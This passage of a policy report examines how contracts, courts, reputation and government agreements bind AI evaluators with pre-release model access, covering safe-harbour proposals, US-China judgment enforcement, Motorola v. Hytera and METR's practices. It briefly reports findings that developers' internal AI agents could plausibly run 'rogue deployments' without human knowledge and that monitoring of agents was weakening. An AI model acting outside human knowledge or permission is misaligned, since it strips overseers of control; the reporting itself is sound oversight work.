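The power to sue can also stop worthwhile research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) studied the testing of models already on sale, usually by people the companies had not invited. It found that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent study of most sensitive flaws. These terms are aimed at criminals but also cover honest testers, and companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

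Researchers adapted in ways that made their work worse. Some waited to see what others got away with and copied it. Some shared findings only with close contacts or studied milder problems that were less likely to annoy the company. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from informal discussions among Longpre, the other authors and their colleagues. The evidence is stronger for the account suspensions than for the lawsuits, which Longpre and colleagues describe as a fear. They do cite actual legal threats against academics in computer security, after which the US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research.

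Longpre and colleagues propose a safe harbour. Companies would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows published rules for reporting flaws, and would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Because criminals could claim to be researchers, they suggest that companies let trusted universities or non-profits decide who qualifies, or offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. This would also reduce favouritism towards people with connections, which they see signs of in company-run programmes.

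The proposal covers only released models. An invited evaluator has more to fear, because its contract may define confidential information broadly. A developer could extend the proposal to invited evaluators by promising not to sue over an honest mistake that the evaluator reports promptly. The developer's trade secrets could stay protected, since the evaluator would still have a duty to keep them. The developer would give up little, because it would not recover its losses from a small non-profit anyway.

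### Taking a judgment across the Pacific

A court can seize property and punish disobedience only where it has power. If a Chinese evaluator leaks a US developer's secrets and owns nothing in the United States, the developer has to ask a Chinese court to enforce its American judgment. No treaty obliges the Chinese court to do so. China Justice Observer's *December 2025 Update* (2025) reports that China has 35 bilateral treaties with terms for enforcing judgments, none of them with the United States.

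Chinese courts then look for reciprocity, meaning they enforce a country's judgments if that country does the same for Chinese ones. They used to require proof that it had already done so. Chambers' *Enforcement of Judgments 2025* (2025) describes 2022 guidance in which the Supreme People's Court relaxed this requirement. It is now enough that the other country's law would allow a Chinese judgment to be enforced, or that the two countries have an understanding or a commitment.

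In 2009 a federal court in California enforced a Chinese judgment against Robinson Helicopter, a US manufacturer, over a crash in China. Chinese courts followed, enforcing a US state court's judgment in 2017 and a federal court's in 2018. ip fray's *Chinese court enforces $73 million U.S. judgment* (2025) reported a far larger case. By the end of 2025 China Justice Observer had collected 23 decisions by courts in the two countries on whether to enforce each other's judgments, some of them refusals.

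The totals are still small. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Chinese Judgments Go Global* reports that Chinese courts recognised 32 foreign judgments from all countries between 2016 and 2025, up from two in the decade before, while foreign courts recognised 21 Chinese ones, up from nine. These figures come from the same organisation and leave out divorces. Enforcement also remains uncertain. In July 2025, ip fray reports, an appeals court of Europe's Unified Patent Court reversed a refusal to require security for legal costs in a dispute between two Chinese companies, because it doubted that a costs order could be enforced in China.

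Defendants commonly resist by staying away from the trial and later complaining that nobody delivered the court papers properly. They can also point to an arbitration clause. In *Sunvalley Solar v. Baoding Tianwei*, a Chinese court refused to enforce a US judgment because the American plaintiff had sued despite agreeing to arbitrate, and the Chinese defendant had not given up its right to arbitrate by failing to appear.

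Debtors in the United States have begun to resist Chinese judgments by attacking China's legal system as a whole. In *Shanghai Yongrun v. Kashi Galaxy*, a New York judge refused to enforce a Chinese judgment because US State Department reports described China's courts as lacking impartiality. An appeals court reversed this, holding that general reports cannot replace evidence about the particular case. A further appeal was pending when Transnational Litigation Blog described the case. The blog treats such arguments as desperate tactics, though one of its writers had testified in a similar case in New Zealand that China's judiciary is trustworthy.

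A US trade-secret judgment is harder to enforce in China because the 2022 guidance excludes judgments on intellectual property and unfair competition, and China protects trade secrets under its unfair-competition law. Even so, a Beijing court has applied the newer reciprocity test to a South Korean intellectual-property judgment. The guidance also lets a court refuse the part of an award that goes well beyond the actual loss. A US developer that expected to collect in China would therefore do better to sue for breach of the NDA than for theft of a trade secret, and should not count on triple damages.

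An order to stop doing something is the hardest kind of court order to enforce across the border. The statutes that most US states use to recognise foreign judgments cover only orders to pay money. Chinese courts enforce only foreign judgments that have taken final effect, which rules out the temporary order a developer needs to prevent an imminent leak.

Two treaties from the Hague Conference, a body that drafts rules for cross-border lawsuits, could make this more predictable. The 2005 convention requires courts to respect contracts that name one country's courts for all disputes. By the end of 2025, the United States and China had both signed it, but neither had ratified it. The 2019 convention covers civil and commercial judgments more widely. The United States had signed it but not ratified it, and China had not signed. Because it excludes intellectual property, it might not help with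 a trade-secret judgment even if both countries joined.

### Why arbitration travels better

The United States and China both belong to the New York Convention of 1958, which requires courts to enforce foreign arbitral awards. In arbitration, the parties agree in advance to let private judges of their choosing decide a dispute. A court may refuse to enforce the award on a few grounds, such as an invalid arbitration agreement, a party that never received notice, or a conflict with the country's public policy. It may not reconsider who was right. In China, a lower court needs approval from the Supreme People's Court to refuse a foreign award.

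Chinese courts recognised and enforced 108 foreign arbitral awards and 972 foreign judgments in 2025, according to Supreme People's Court figures reported in the Chinese law firm newsletter JTN (2026). The total for judgments probably includes many divorces, so the higher number may not mean that judgments fare better than awards. Enforcing 108 awards in one year is a strong record compared with the 32 judgments in ten years on China Justice Observer's list.

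Arbitration also means that neither side has to trust the other's courts to decide the case, and a private hearing is less likely to expose the secret in dispute. A case about unreleased models could go to arbitrators in Singapore or Hong Kong. Hong Kong has an advantage because a 2019 arrangement lets parties to arbitrations run there by approved institutions ask mainland courts for temporary orders. Such an order is one of the few ways a foreign developer can stop a leak in China while a case abroad is still going on.

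Arbitration has gaps as well. Both countries apply the Convention only to commercial disputes. A paid testing contract almost certainly qualifies, but it is less clear that an unpaid evaluation by a non-profit does. A winner can also lose the Convention's benefit by turning the award into a court judgment and trying to enforce the judgment abroad instead. In *Rockefeller Technology Investments v. Changzhou SinoType*, an American investment partnership won an award against a Chinese company and had a California court turn it into a judgment. The two sides then disputed whether the Chinese company had received proper notice of the court case. According to Transnational Litigation Blog, a Chinese court would probably question the American procedure if asked to enforce that judgment. Taking the award itself to China would have avoided some of these problems, though a Chinese court would still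 check whether the company had proper notice of the arbitration.

### Motorola's nine years

The dispute between Motorola Solutions and Hytera, which both make two-way radios, shows how this works when the sums are large. Hytera, based in Shenzhen, hired three Motorola engineers who had downloaded thousands of confidential documents and source-code files before leaving, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2024). Hytera then launched radios that worked almost exactly like Motorola's.

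Motorola Solutions' *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, describes most of what followed. The Bureau's *U.S. Judge Fines Chinese Telecom Firm Hytera $50 Million for Trade-Secret Theft* gives the size of the jury's award, and Motorola Solutions' *Hytera Continues to Use Stolen Trade Secrets* reports the contempt finding.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Motorola sues in federal court in Illinois |
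| 2020 | A jury awards $764.6 million, which the court later cuts to $543.7 million plus interest and costs; two of Hytera's US subsidiaries enter bankruptcy |
| 2022 | The court orders Hytera to pay royalties on radios that use the stolen secrets |
| August 2023 | The court holds Hytera in contempt for not paying, and Hytera makes its first royalty payment |
| July 2024 | An appeals court upholds $407.4 million for trade secrets and orders a lower figure for copyright |
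| January 2025 | Hytera pleads guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets |
| March 2026 | The court fines Hytera $50 million and orders it to pay Motorola $100 million a year |
| July 2026 | Hytera has paid $232 million of the award |

The appeals court held that an American law could apply to a theft that took place mostly in Malaysia and China, because one act in the United States that helps the scheme along is enough. Hytera's promotion of the radios at US trade shows qualified, so Motorola could claim Hytera's profits from sales worldwide. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Transnational Litigation Blog's *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit’s Motorola Decision* (2024) argues that the decision applies US law further abroad than the Supreme Court's earlier rulings would suggest, but lower courts have begun to follow it.

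World Law Group's *Trade Secret Remedies After Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corp. Ltd* (2024) explains that the trial court had also set the punitive part of the award at twice the compensation. About $270 million of the $407.4 million was therefore punitive, and a Chinese court could refuse to enforce that part. In 2024 Motorola and Hytera were also fighting competing cases in Illinois and China.

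Motorola did receive money, largely because Hytera had something to lose in the United States. The first royalties came after the contempt finding. Paying the $100 million a year is a condition of Hytera's probation in the criminal case, so Hytera risks further punishment if it stops. Even so, six years after the verdict Hytera had paid a little over two fifths of the $543.7 million, and the court had still not set the new copyright figure. In July 2026, Wood (2026) reported in *7th Circ. Questions Contempt On Hytera Radio Redesign* that appeals judges seemed unsure whether the royalty order covered Hytera's redesigned radios. By August the companies were arguing about a newer model.

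Individuals have been harder to reach. US prosecutors charged seven Hytera employees in 2021. One pleaded guilty and agreed to cooperate, and according to The Bureau, arrest warrants for the other six were still outstanding in March 2026. Criminal cases against companies continue. In November 2026 a US jury convicted the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets (Evertiq, *Huawei convicted of stealing trade secret*, 2026), but acquitted it of racketeering, the most serious charge.

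### What each evaluator could be held to

Suppose that a private American evaluator tests an unreleased Chinese model and leaks what it learns. The Chinese developer could sue in the United States, where a judge could, within days, order the evaluator to stop. It could also sue under US trade-secret law. In *Beijing Meishe v. TikTok*, described by Mondaq, a Chinese software company claimed that TikTok had used source code stolen in China, and a California court relied on the Motorola ruling to hold that the act in the United States need not be the theft itself. The developer could instead win in China or in arbitration and ask an American court to collect, and it would have a good chance if it had served the papers properly. Hourly legal fees would be an obstacle, as they are for many Chinese creditors, according to Transnational Litigation Blog. The evaluator would also probably run out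 of money before the developer had recovered its loss.

A private Chinese evaluator would formally owe a US developer much the same duties. If it leaked the developer's secrets, the developer could ask a Chinese court for an order to stop and for damages, but it would have to trust that court with a dispute over valuable American technology. The developer could more easily accept arbitration in Hong Kong, and mainland courts would be fairly likely to enforce the award. They might also enforce a California judgment for breach of the NDA, but a judgment for trade-secret theft would fall under the exclusion in the 2022 guidance.

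American courts could act directly against an evaluator with enough ties to the United States. Mondaq describes a case in which a judge let a trade-secret claim proceed against a man in Canada partly because he had discussed the confidential information on a visit to Chicago. An evaluator that never travelled to the United States and kept no money there would be beyond those courts' reach. The developer would then do better to sue whichever company used the secret, as long as that company sold something in the United States. Motorola sued such a company and had records of downloaded files to prove the theft, but it was still collecting money nine years later.

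## What does a continuing relationship add to a contract?

A developer that suspects a small non-profit of leaking usually won't have records of downloaded files, as Motorola did, or a defendant that can pay damages. Developers still invite evaluators in, partly because each side expects to deal with the other again and would lose something by cheating. Lawyers and economists studied such relationships among manufacturers and merchants long before anyone tested AI models.

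### Doing business without lawyers

In *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) reported how 68 businessmen and lawyers said companies handle their agreements. Almost all of the 43 companies had plants in Wisconsin. Many paid little attention to whether their contracts would stand up in court. One packaging manufacturer checked its records and found that three quarters of its orders in 1953 had no agreed terms or no binding contract.

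Companies also ignored the rights they did have. By law, a buyer who cancelled an order owed the seller its expenses and lost profit. All ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about this expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel, and all 17 sales staff said they often had to accept such cancellations. One purchasing agent said, "One doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business". None of the purchasing agents or sales managers had been through a trial over a contract.

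Companies used other penalties instead of going to court. An unhappy buyer could withhold payment or take its next order elsewhere, and some buyers sent report cards on a supplier to its senior managers. Salesmen and purchasing agents had often known each other for years. Gossip about bad suppliers spread through trade associations and country clubs, and a company could fire production staff who let customers down too often.

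Macaulay called these findings preliminary and warned that his sample might be biased. Bozovic and Hadfield also interviewed a small number of firms. They found that the firms relied on informal enforcement too, but tailored their contracts, consulted them when problems arose and often amended them. Outside access to AI models looks more like this modern pattern, since both sides negotiate detailed terms that they may never take to court.

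Macaulay's explanation also depended on conditions that AI evaluation lacks. Buyers could test most products to see whether they had received what they ordered, and could insure against many failures or order from two suppliers. A developer cannot check what an evaluator remembers, and a second supplier is no help once a competitor has learned a secret.

### When keeping a secret pays

*A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) states the businessmen's habit as a rule. Each side decides for itself whether to continue, and stops only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of continuing. No outsider checks for violations or imposes penalties.

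Adding a court to Telser's rule gives a condition for an evaluator that could profit from leaking a developer's secret. It keeps its promise if

g ≤ q(eD + δv/(1−δ))

where

- g is the one-off gain from the leak;
- q is the chance that the developer discovers the leak and traces it to the evaluator;
- e is the chance that a court then makes the evaluator pay;
- D is the amount it would have to pay;
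- v is the value to the evaluator of each further period of access;
- δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the evaluator puts on the next period compared with the present one.

The condition assumes that one discovered breach ends access for good. The evaluator then loses δv in the next period, δ²v in the one after, and so on, for a total of δv/(1−δ). If v = 1 and δ = 0.9, the lost access is worth 9. The table sets g at 3 and D at 5, and the numbers are illustrative.

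| Situation | q | e | v | Right-hand side | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts usually enforce | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 × (4 + 9) = 6.5 | Holds |
| No court, leaks hard to trace | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 | Fails |
| No court, leaks often traced | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 | Holds |
| Courts usually enforce, but no future access | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | Fails |

Detection can therefore substitute for a court. Without a court, the promise holds if the developer has at least a one-in-three chance of tracing a leak. The court in the first row lowers that threshold only to about 0.23. A developer that doubts it could collect damages may gain more from better records of who saw what than from a stricter contract. Neither helps much if q is close to zero, and q may well be low when someone reveals a secret over dinner.

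The weight δ also accounts for the chance that there will be no next period. An evaluator that is about to close has little future access to lose. If δ falls to 0.5, future access is worth only 1. The right-hand side is then 2.5 even with the court, so the promise fails.

An employee's incentives can differ from the organisation's. If one of the six people in the London example passes a secret to a competitor in return for a job, the employee benefits while the evaluator loses its access. The evaluator has to use its own rules to make the employee bear a loss too, as Macaulay's manufacturers did when they fired production staff.

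### When other developers hear about it

A leaker loses more if other developers also shut it out. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, examined how this could work among merchants who rarely met the same partner twice. Their example was the Champagne fairs of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, where merchants sometimes promised to deliver goods later. By the time poor goods arrived, the seller might have left town, and no local judge could seize his property.

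In their model, two traders meet and each chooses to be honest or to cheat. Both earn 1 if both are honest and nothing if both cheat. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. The traders follow a rule that the next person to meet a cheater cheats him in return, and the community then treats him normally again. Milgrom and colleagues proved that nobody gains by departing from this rule if the traders' patience, δ, is at least as large as both (α−1)/(1+β) and β/(1+β). The first fraction is the patience a trader needs to resist cheating an honest partner, and the second is the patience a known cheater needs to accept his punishment. With α = 2 and β = 1, both fractions equal one half.

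The result holds even if no two traders meet again, but only if everyone knows who has cheated. Milgrom and colleagues argue that gathering and spreading this news was the hard part, and that the fairs' judges made it easier. A merchant had to ask a judge about a new partner's record before trading, or lose the right to bring a dispute later. The judges could not force a merchant who had left the fair to pay, but a merchant who ignored them risked a boycott.

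If developers shared news of leaks, the result in the second row of the table, where the promise failed, would change. If four developers each offered the evaluator access worth 1 per period and all four shut it out after a leak, the lost access would be worth 36. With q = 0.1 and no court, the right-hand side would rise from 0.9 to 3.6, and the promise would hold.

The historical evidence that reputation can do this alone is weaker than the mathematics. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that eleventh-century Maghribi traders around the Mediterranean controlled their overseas agents through a reputation-based coalition, because courts could enforce little. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, modelled how passing on information supported that coalition. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions,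 and Social Capital*, replied that none of Greif's examples showed such a coalition, and that the traders went to court over agency agreements. Greif rejected their criticism in *Contract enforcement and institutions among the Maghribi Traders*. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, calls the idea of a separate merchants' law a myth.

Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders belonged to a network of trusted associates that helped to enforce agreements. Both sides therefore agree that reputation played some role, but they disagree about whether it worked without courts. Evaluators and developers in the same country do not have to settle that question, because they can rely on both courts and reputation.

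There is no public evidence that AI developers have an agreed way to warn each other about an evaluator. A formal warning would be awkward because it would tell competitors that a secret had leaked, so gossip is more likely. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports METR's disclosure that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies. News of a careless evaluator could probably spread through such places as easily as gossip spread through Macaulay's country clubs.

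News about developers is more public, because some evaluators publish it. SecureBio disclosed that it received four business days with GPT-6 Astra before the model's release, although OpenAI had agreed to five. The AEF-1 standard suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. But NPR describes no boycott, and a small evaluator that refused to work with OpenAI would lose access to one of the most important sets of models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". The expectation of future dealings therefore constrains evaluators more than developers.

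### Earning the next invitation

Anthropic's right to approve new evaluators' reports fits this theory. The company told Reuters that it would keep this right while newcomers learned how its models operate. A developer starts with tight control because it does not know how patient a newcomer is or how the newcomer would respond to a tempting offer, and it relaxes that control as evidence builds up. Anthropic's access tiers work as a probation period. They also give an evaluator more to lose as it moves up, which should make it more careful with secrets.

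METR has spent years trying to look like a safe partner. Its confidentiality policy restricts information about an unreleased model to the researchers working on it. Staff call each such model by an animal codename, even in private conversations where everyone knows which model it is. Only the people evaluating a model can see its answers, and METR makes a secret copy of its testing code for each evaluation. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

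Much of the policy aims to prevent accidental disclosure. Staff learn that a calendar entry may appear on the screen outside a meeting room, and that a bet on a public prediction market may reveal inside knowledge. They also learn not to confirm that METR has no access to a model, since someone could work out by elimination which models it does have access to. METR logs slips and near misses and reviews what went wrong.

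These measures raise q, because if only three people knew about a model, a developer that suspects METR of a leak has only three people to ask about. METR also spends time and money on the measures that it recovers only if developers keep inviting it, which gives developers some reason to believe that it values future access. The measures don't prove this, because a patient dishonest evaluator could adopt the same rules while waiting for a secret worth selling.

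The policy also requires METR's staff to back up any public comment on a company with public information alone. Except in official communications, they should avoid sweeping judgments, such as the claim that a company has nothing close to a certain ability. This is sensible, because even a vague remark from someone with inside access can reveal a lot. But it keeps some of the best-informed people outside the companies from sharing their general impressions, even when no contract forbids it.

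### OpenAI fires three researchers

The relationship between a developer and an evaluator also depends on the developer's employees, who decide what to hand over and explain what it means. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

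Korbak said OpenAI told him in a meeting that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that "talking to METR was my job" and believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. His posts appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and had implied that he leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety committees, described in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

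OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full, OpenAI mentioned a significant breach beyond what the letter described. It said that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and that it forgives good-faith mistakes. It also said it agreed with the letter's requests, including that it keep its promise to bring in outside assessors.

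The public evidence cannot settle this. OpenAI has not said what the three disclosed, and the researchers say they do not know what it thinks they disclosed. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record, but he accepts that the company may have legal and ethical reasons to keep quiet. The two accounts also overlap more than the dispute suggests, because someone whose job is to explain a security failure to outsiders could easily share more than is permitted.

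For outside access, the effect on other employees may matter more than who was right. Balesni said former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups, according to CNBC (2026). If they now share only what a lawyer has cleared, evaluators will learn less even though the contracts have not changed. The letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. Apollo's November agreement sets rules for such contact, but only for its own staff.

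Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but it did not. According to METR's *Updates*, on 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found several new vulnerabilities. Some or all of that work may have preceded the dismissals, but the November agreement came after them. The relationship survived even though OpenAI had removed the person who ran much of it.

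### The cost to the report

The threat that protects a secret can also discourage criticism. Suppose the evaluator has a true finding that would embarrass the developer, and believes there is an even chance of losing access if it publishes. Using the earlier numbers, its expected loss from publishing would be 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, the same expected loss that made leaking unattractive in the third row of the table. A developer willing to retaliate could deter honest criticism more easily than secret dealing, because it is certain to notice a critical report but may never discover a leak.

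METR's own account gives some support to this worry. Because it needed good relations with the companies, METR let them leave its *Frontier Risk Report* silently and set a fairly high bar for contesting their redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capability or safety, which would have been useful to a reader choosing between the four companies' products or a legislator deciding which one needs attention.

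METR replied that it stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to follow clearer standards on what companies must disclose. The report was unflattering overall, since METR concluded that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR has not visibly lost access because of its critical work either. OpenAI signed a new agreement with it three months after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

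This is good evidence that criticism does not automatically end the relationship. Retaliation is damaging to a developer that has just publicly promised to welcome outside scrutiny. But the evidence covers only the criticism that METR published, and METR says it withheld some.

### What independent money changes

An evaluator has more reason to please a developer if it depends on that developer for income as well as access. METR has removed most of the financial pressure. It says on its website that it is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of leading developers. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC. OpenAI did not pay METR for the Hugging Face investigation.

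With that money, METR could lose a developer's cooperation and still pay its staff, but it would lose the access its research depends on and the free use of commercial models that developers also provide. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR says these benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship" with the companies. Grants would not change the close personal relationships that some of METR's staff and collaborators have with people who work there.

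Faculty, Accenture's AI business and the first evaluator to agree to work inside Anthropic, has a different arrangement. Anthropic is paying for the work directly because it considers the work urgent, though it thinks pooled or government funding would be better in the long run. Accenture has a separate deal with Anthropic to encourage companies to adopt its AI tools. That deal gives Accenture more to lose if Faculty leaks a secret or writes a damaging report.

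Independent funding could weaken the protection of secrets, because it makes each further invitation less valuable to the evaluator. If v falls from 1 to 0.6 in the third row of the table, the right-hand side drops from 4.5 to 2.7 and the promise no longer holds. But a well-funded non-profit probably also gains less from a leak, since it needs the money less and has no competing product to improve. A developer that is still worried can improve its records or strengthen the contract. Either would be better than keeping evaluators poor, which also makes them easier to influence.

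Kokotajlo told NPR that the balance of power will change only if the law requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be. A developer could then no longer end all outside scrutiny by declining to invite evaluators back. In September 2026 California's governor signed one bill that sets up a framework for independent verification organisations and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic supported both bills. Freedman, whose group designed the verification scheme, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping" their work.

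## What binds an evaluator that belongs to a government?

Government evaluators have some advantages over a non-profit such as METR. Taxes fund them, so a developer cannot threaten their income, and a treasury can pay damages that would close a small charity. But a government also decides when anyone may sue it, and its intelligence agencies would like to see whatever its evaluators see.

### How CAISI and UK AISI obtain models

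CAISI, the US testing centre, relies on voluntary agreements. The earliest, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date to August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, said at the time that each was a memorandum of understanding giving access to major new models before and after release.

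In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect its new instructions. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released. Developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

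NIST announced the agreements without publishing their terms, so outsiders can only reason about their legal force. No federal law requires a developer to sign. Developers care more about whether they could hold the government to a promise of secrecy. The Tucker Act lets anyone who has a contract with the United States sue it for money in the Court of Federal Claims. The developer would have to show that an official with authority to bind the government meant to do so, and that each side gave something in return. A memorandum that only records good intentions would fail this test, while a signed NDA might pass it.

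Federal laboratories can also sign a more formal cooperative research and development agreement. The statute behind these agreements forbids the laboratory to disclose a partner's trade secrets and lets it withhold some of its own results for up to five years. NIST has used them for a consortium of AI organisations but has not announced whether the developers' agreements take this form.

Secrecy can prevent courts from enforcing even a binding contract. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two companies and the government disputed a cancelled contract for a stealth aircraft. The Supreme Court found that judges could not resolve the dispute without exposing military secrets, so it left both sides where they were before the lawsuit. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, so a developer that sued over what happened there might get the same result.

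UK AISI has no power to demand a model either. When the British government launched the institute in 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator. The government has since published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which set out areas of cooperation without creating legal duties. A separate NDA could be binding, because the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue the British state for breach of contract. But the Act does not allow injunctions against the state in ordinary civil cases, so a developer could win damages or a declaration that the government was in the wrong, but not the emergency order it could seek against the invented evaluator in London.

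### What the June 2026 order changed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It directed officials to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to "covered frontier models", meaning models with advanced abilities in hacking and cyber defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides which models qualify, using a classified set of tests.

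The order moved authority away from the Commerce Department. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency lead the work and consult NIST, among other bodies. Austin and Barsky (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, noted that this gives the NSA and the Treasury central oversight roles under an administration that had previously favoured an almost hands-off approach.

Access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which may be some time before the public gets it. Developers can work with the government to choose those partners. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, and the final order has no criteria for choosing the partners.

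The order makes access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". That covers most of what a developer would want from a contract. But under its final section, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States or its officials. This clause is standard in executive orders and does not remove rights under other laws. A developer whose secrets leaked would therefore have to rely on those laws or on a separate signed agreement.

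Any more specific promises may be in the framework, which the administration finished by August and has kept secret. The White House briefed companies on it privately, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose that a review took place, though OpenAI's chief executive revealed that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review.

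The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined to hand over key documents.

The framework may also be less voluntary than it looks. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an August article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that the framework applies only to models whose weights are private. In the article, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, called it a system of "soft compliance" because a company cannot really refuse once the White House sees a national-security risk. Her view gains some support from the Commerce Department's use of an export-control order, also in June, to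 restrict two of Anthropic's models.

A bill that two members of Congress introduced in November would remove the ambiguity. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA covered models before release, along with information about their training. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

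### Suing your own government

A developer that lends a model to its own government has three main legal protections against a leak.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets they learn through their work, unless another law authorises it. Offenders lose their jobs and face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Act gives companies no right to sue under it, though a company can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information.

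FOIA exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court read the exemption broadly, holding that information is confidential at least where its owner normally keeps it private and the government received it with an assurance of privacy. The weaknesses of an unreleased model would easily qualify. If a developer learns that an agency is about to release them anyway, it can sue to stop the release.

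The right to compensation comes from the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court decided how far this rule covers information. Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23 million on the health, safety and environmental studies it needed to register its pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) planned to use the studies when it considered competitors' applications and to publish some of the data. The Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that disclosing one can destroy its value because the owner can no longer keep others from using it.

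Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on what the government had promised when it received each study.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could it claim compensation? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No express promise of confidentiality | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes, if the EPA's use or disclosure broke the promise and destroyed value |
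| After September 1978 | A published scheme for limited use and disclosure | No, if the EPA followed the scheme |

An AI developer should therefore get an explicit written promise of confidentiality before it submits a model, and mark what it considers secret. It should also read the terms closely, because a company that knowingly accepts a use cannot later call that use a taking. NIST has announced that evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests and give regular feedback through a group of national-security experts from several agencies. A developer that signs knowing this would have trouble arguing that CAISI took its property by showing results to the Defense Department.

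The *Monsanto* remedy also comes too late to keep information secret. The Supreme Court would not block the EPA in advance, because the company could sue for compensation afterwards. Compensation from a government is still worth more than a judgment that a bankrupt evaluator cannot pay.

These laws protect developers better than they protect the public's interest in the results. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that CAISI, which the administration has renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Developers therefore have little reason to fear that the centre will embarrass them publicly, though those with good results may regret that it no longer publishes.

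### When the evaluator is an ally

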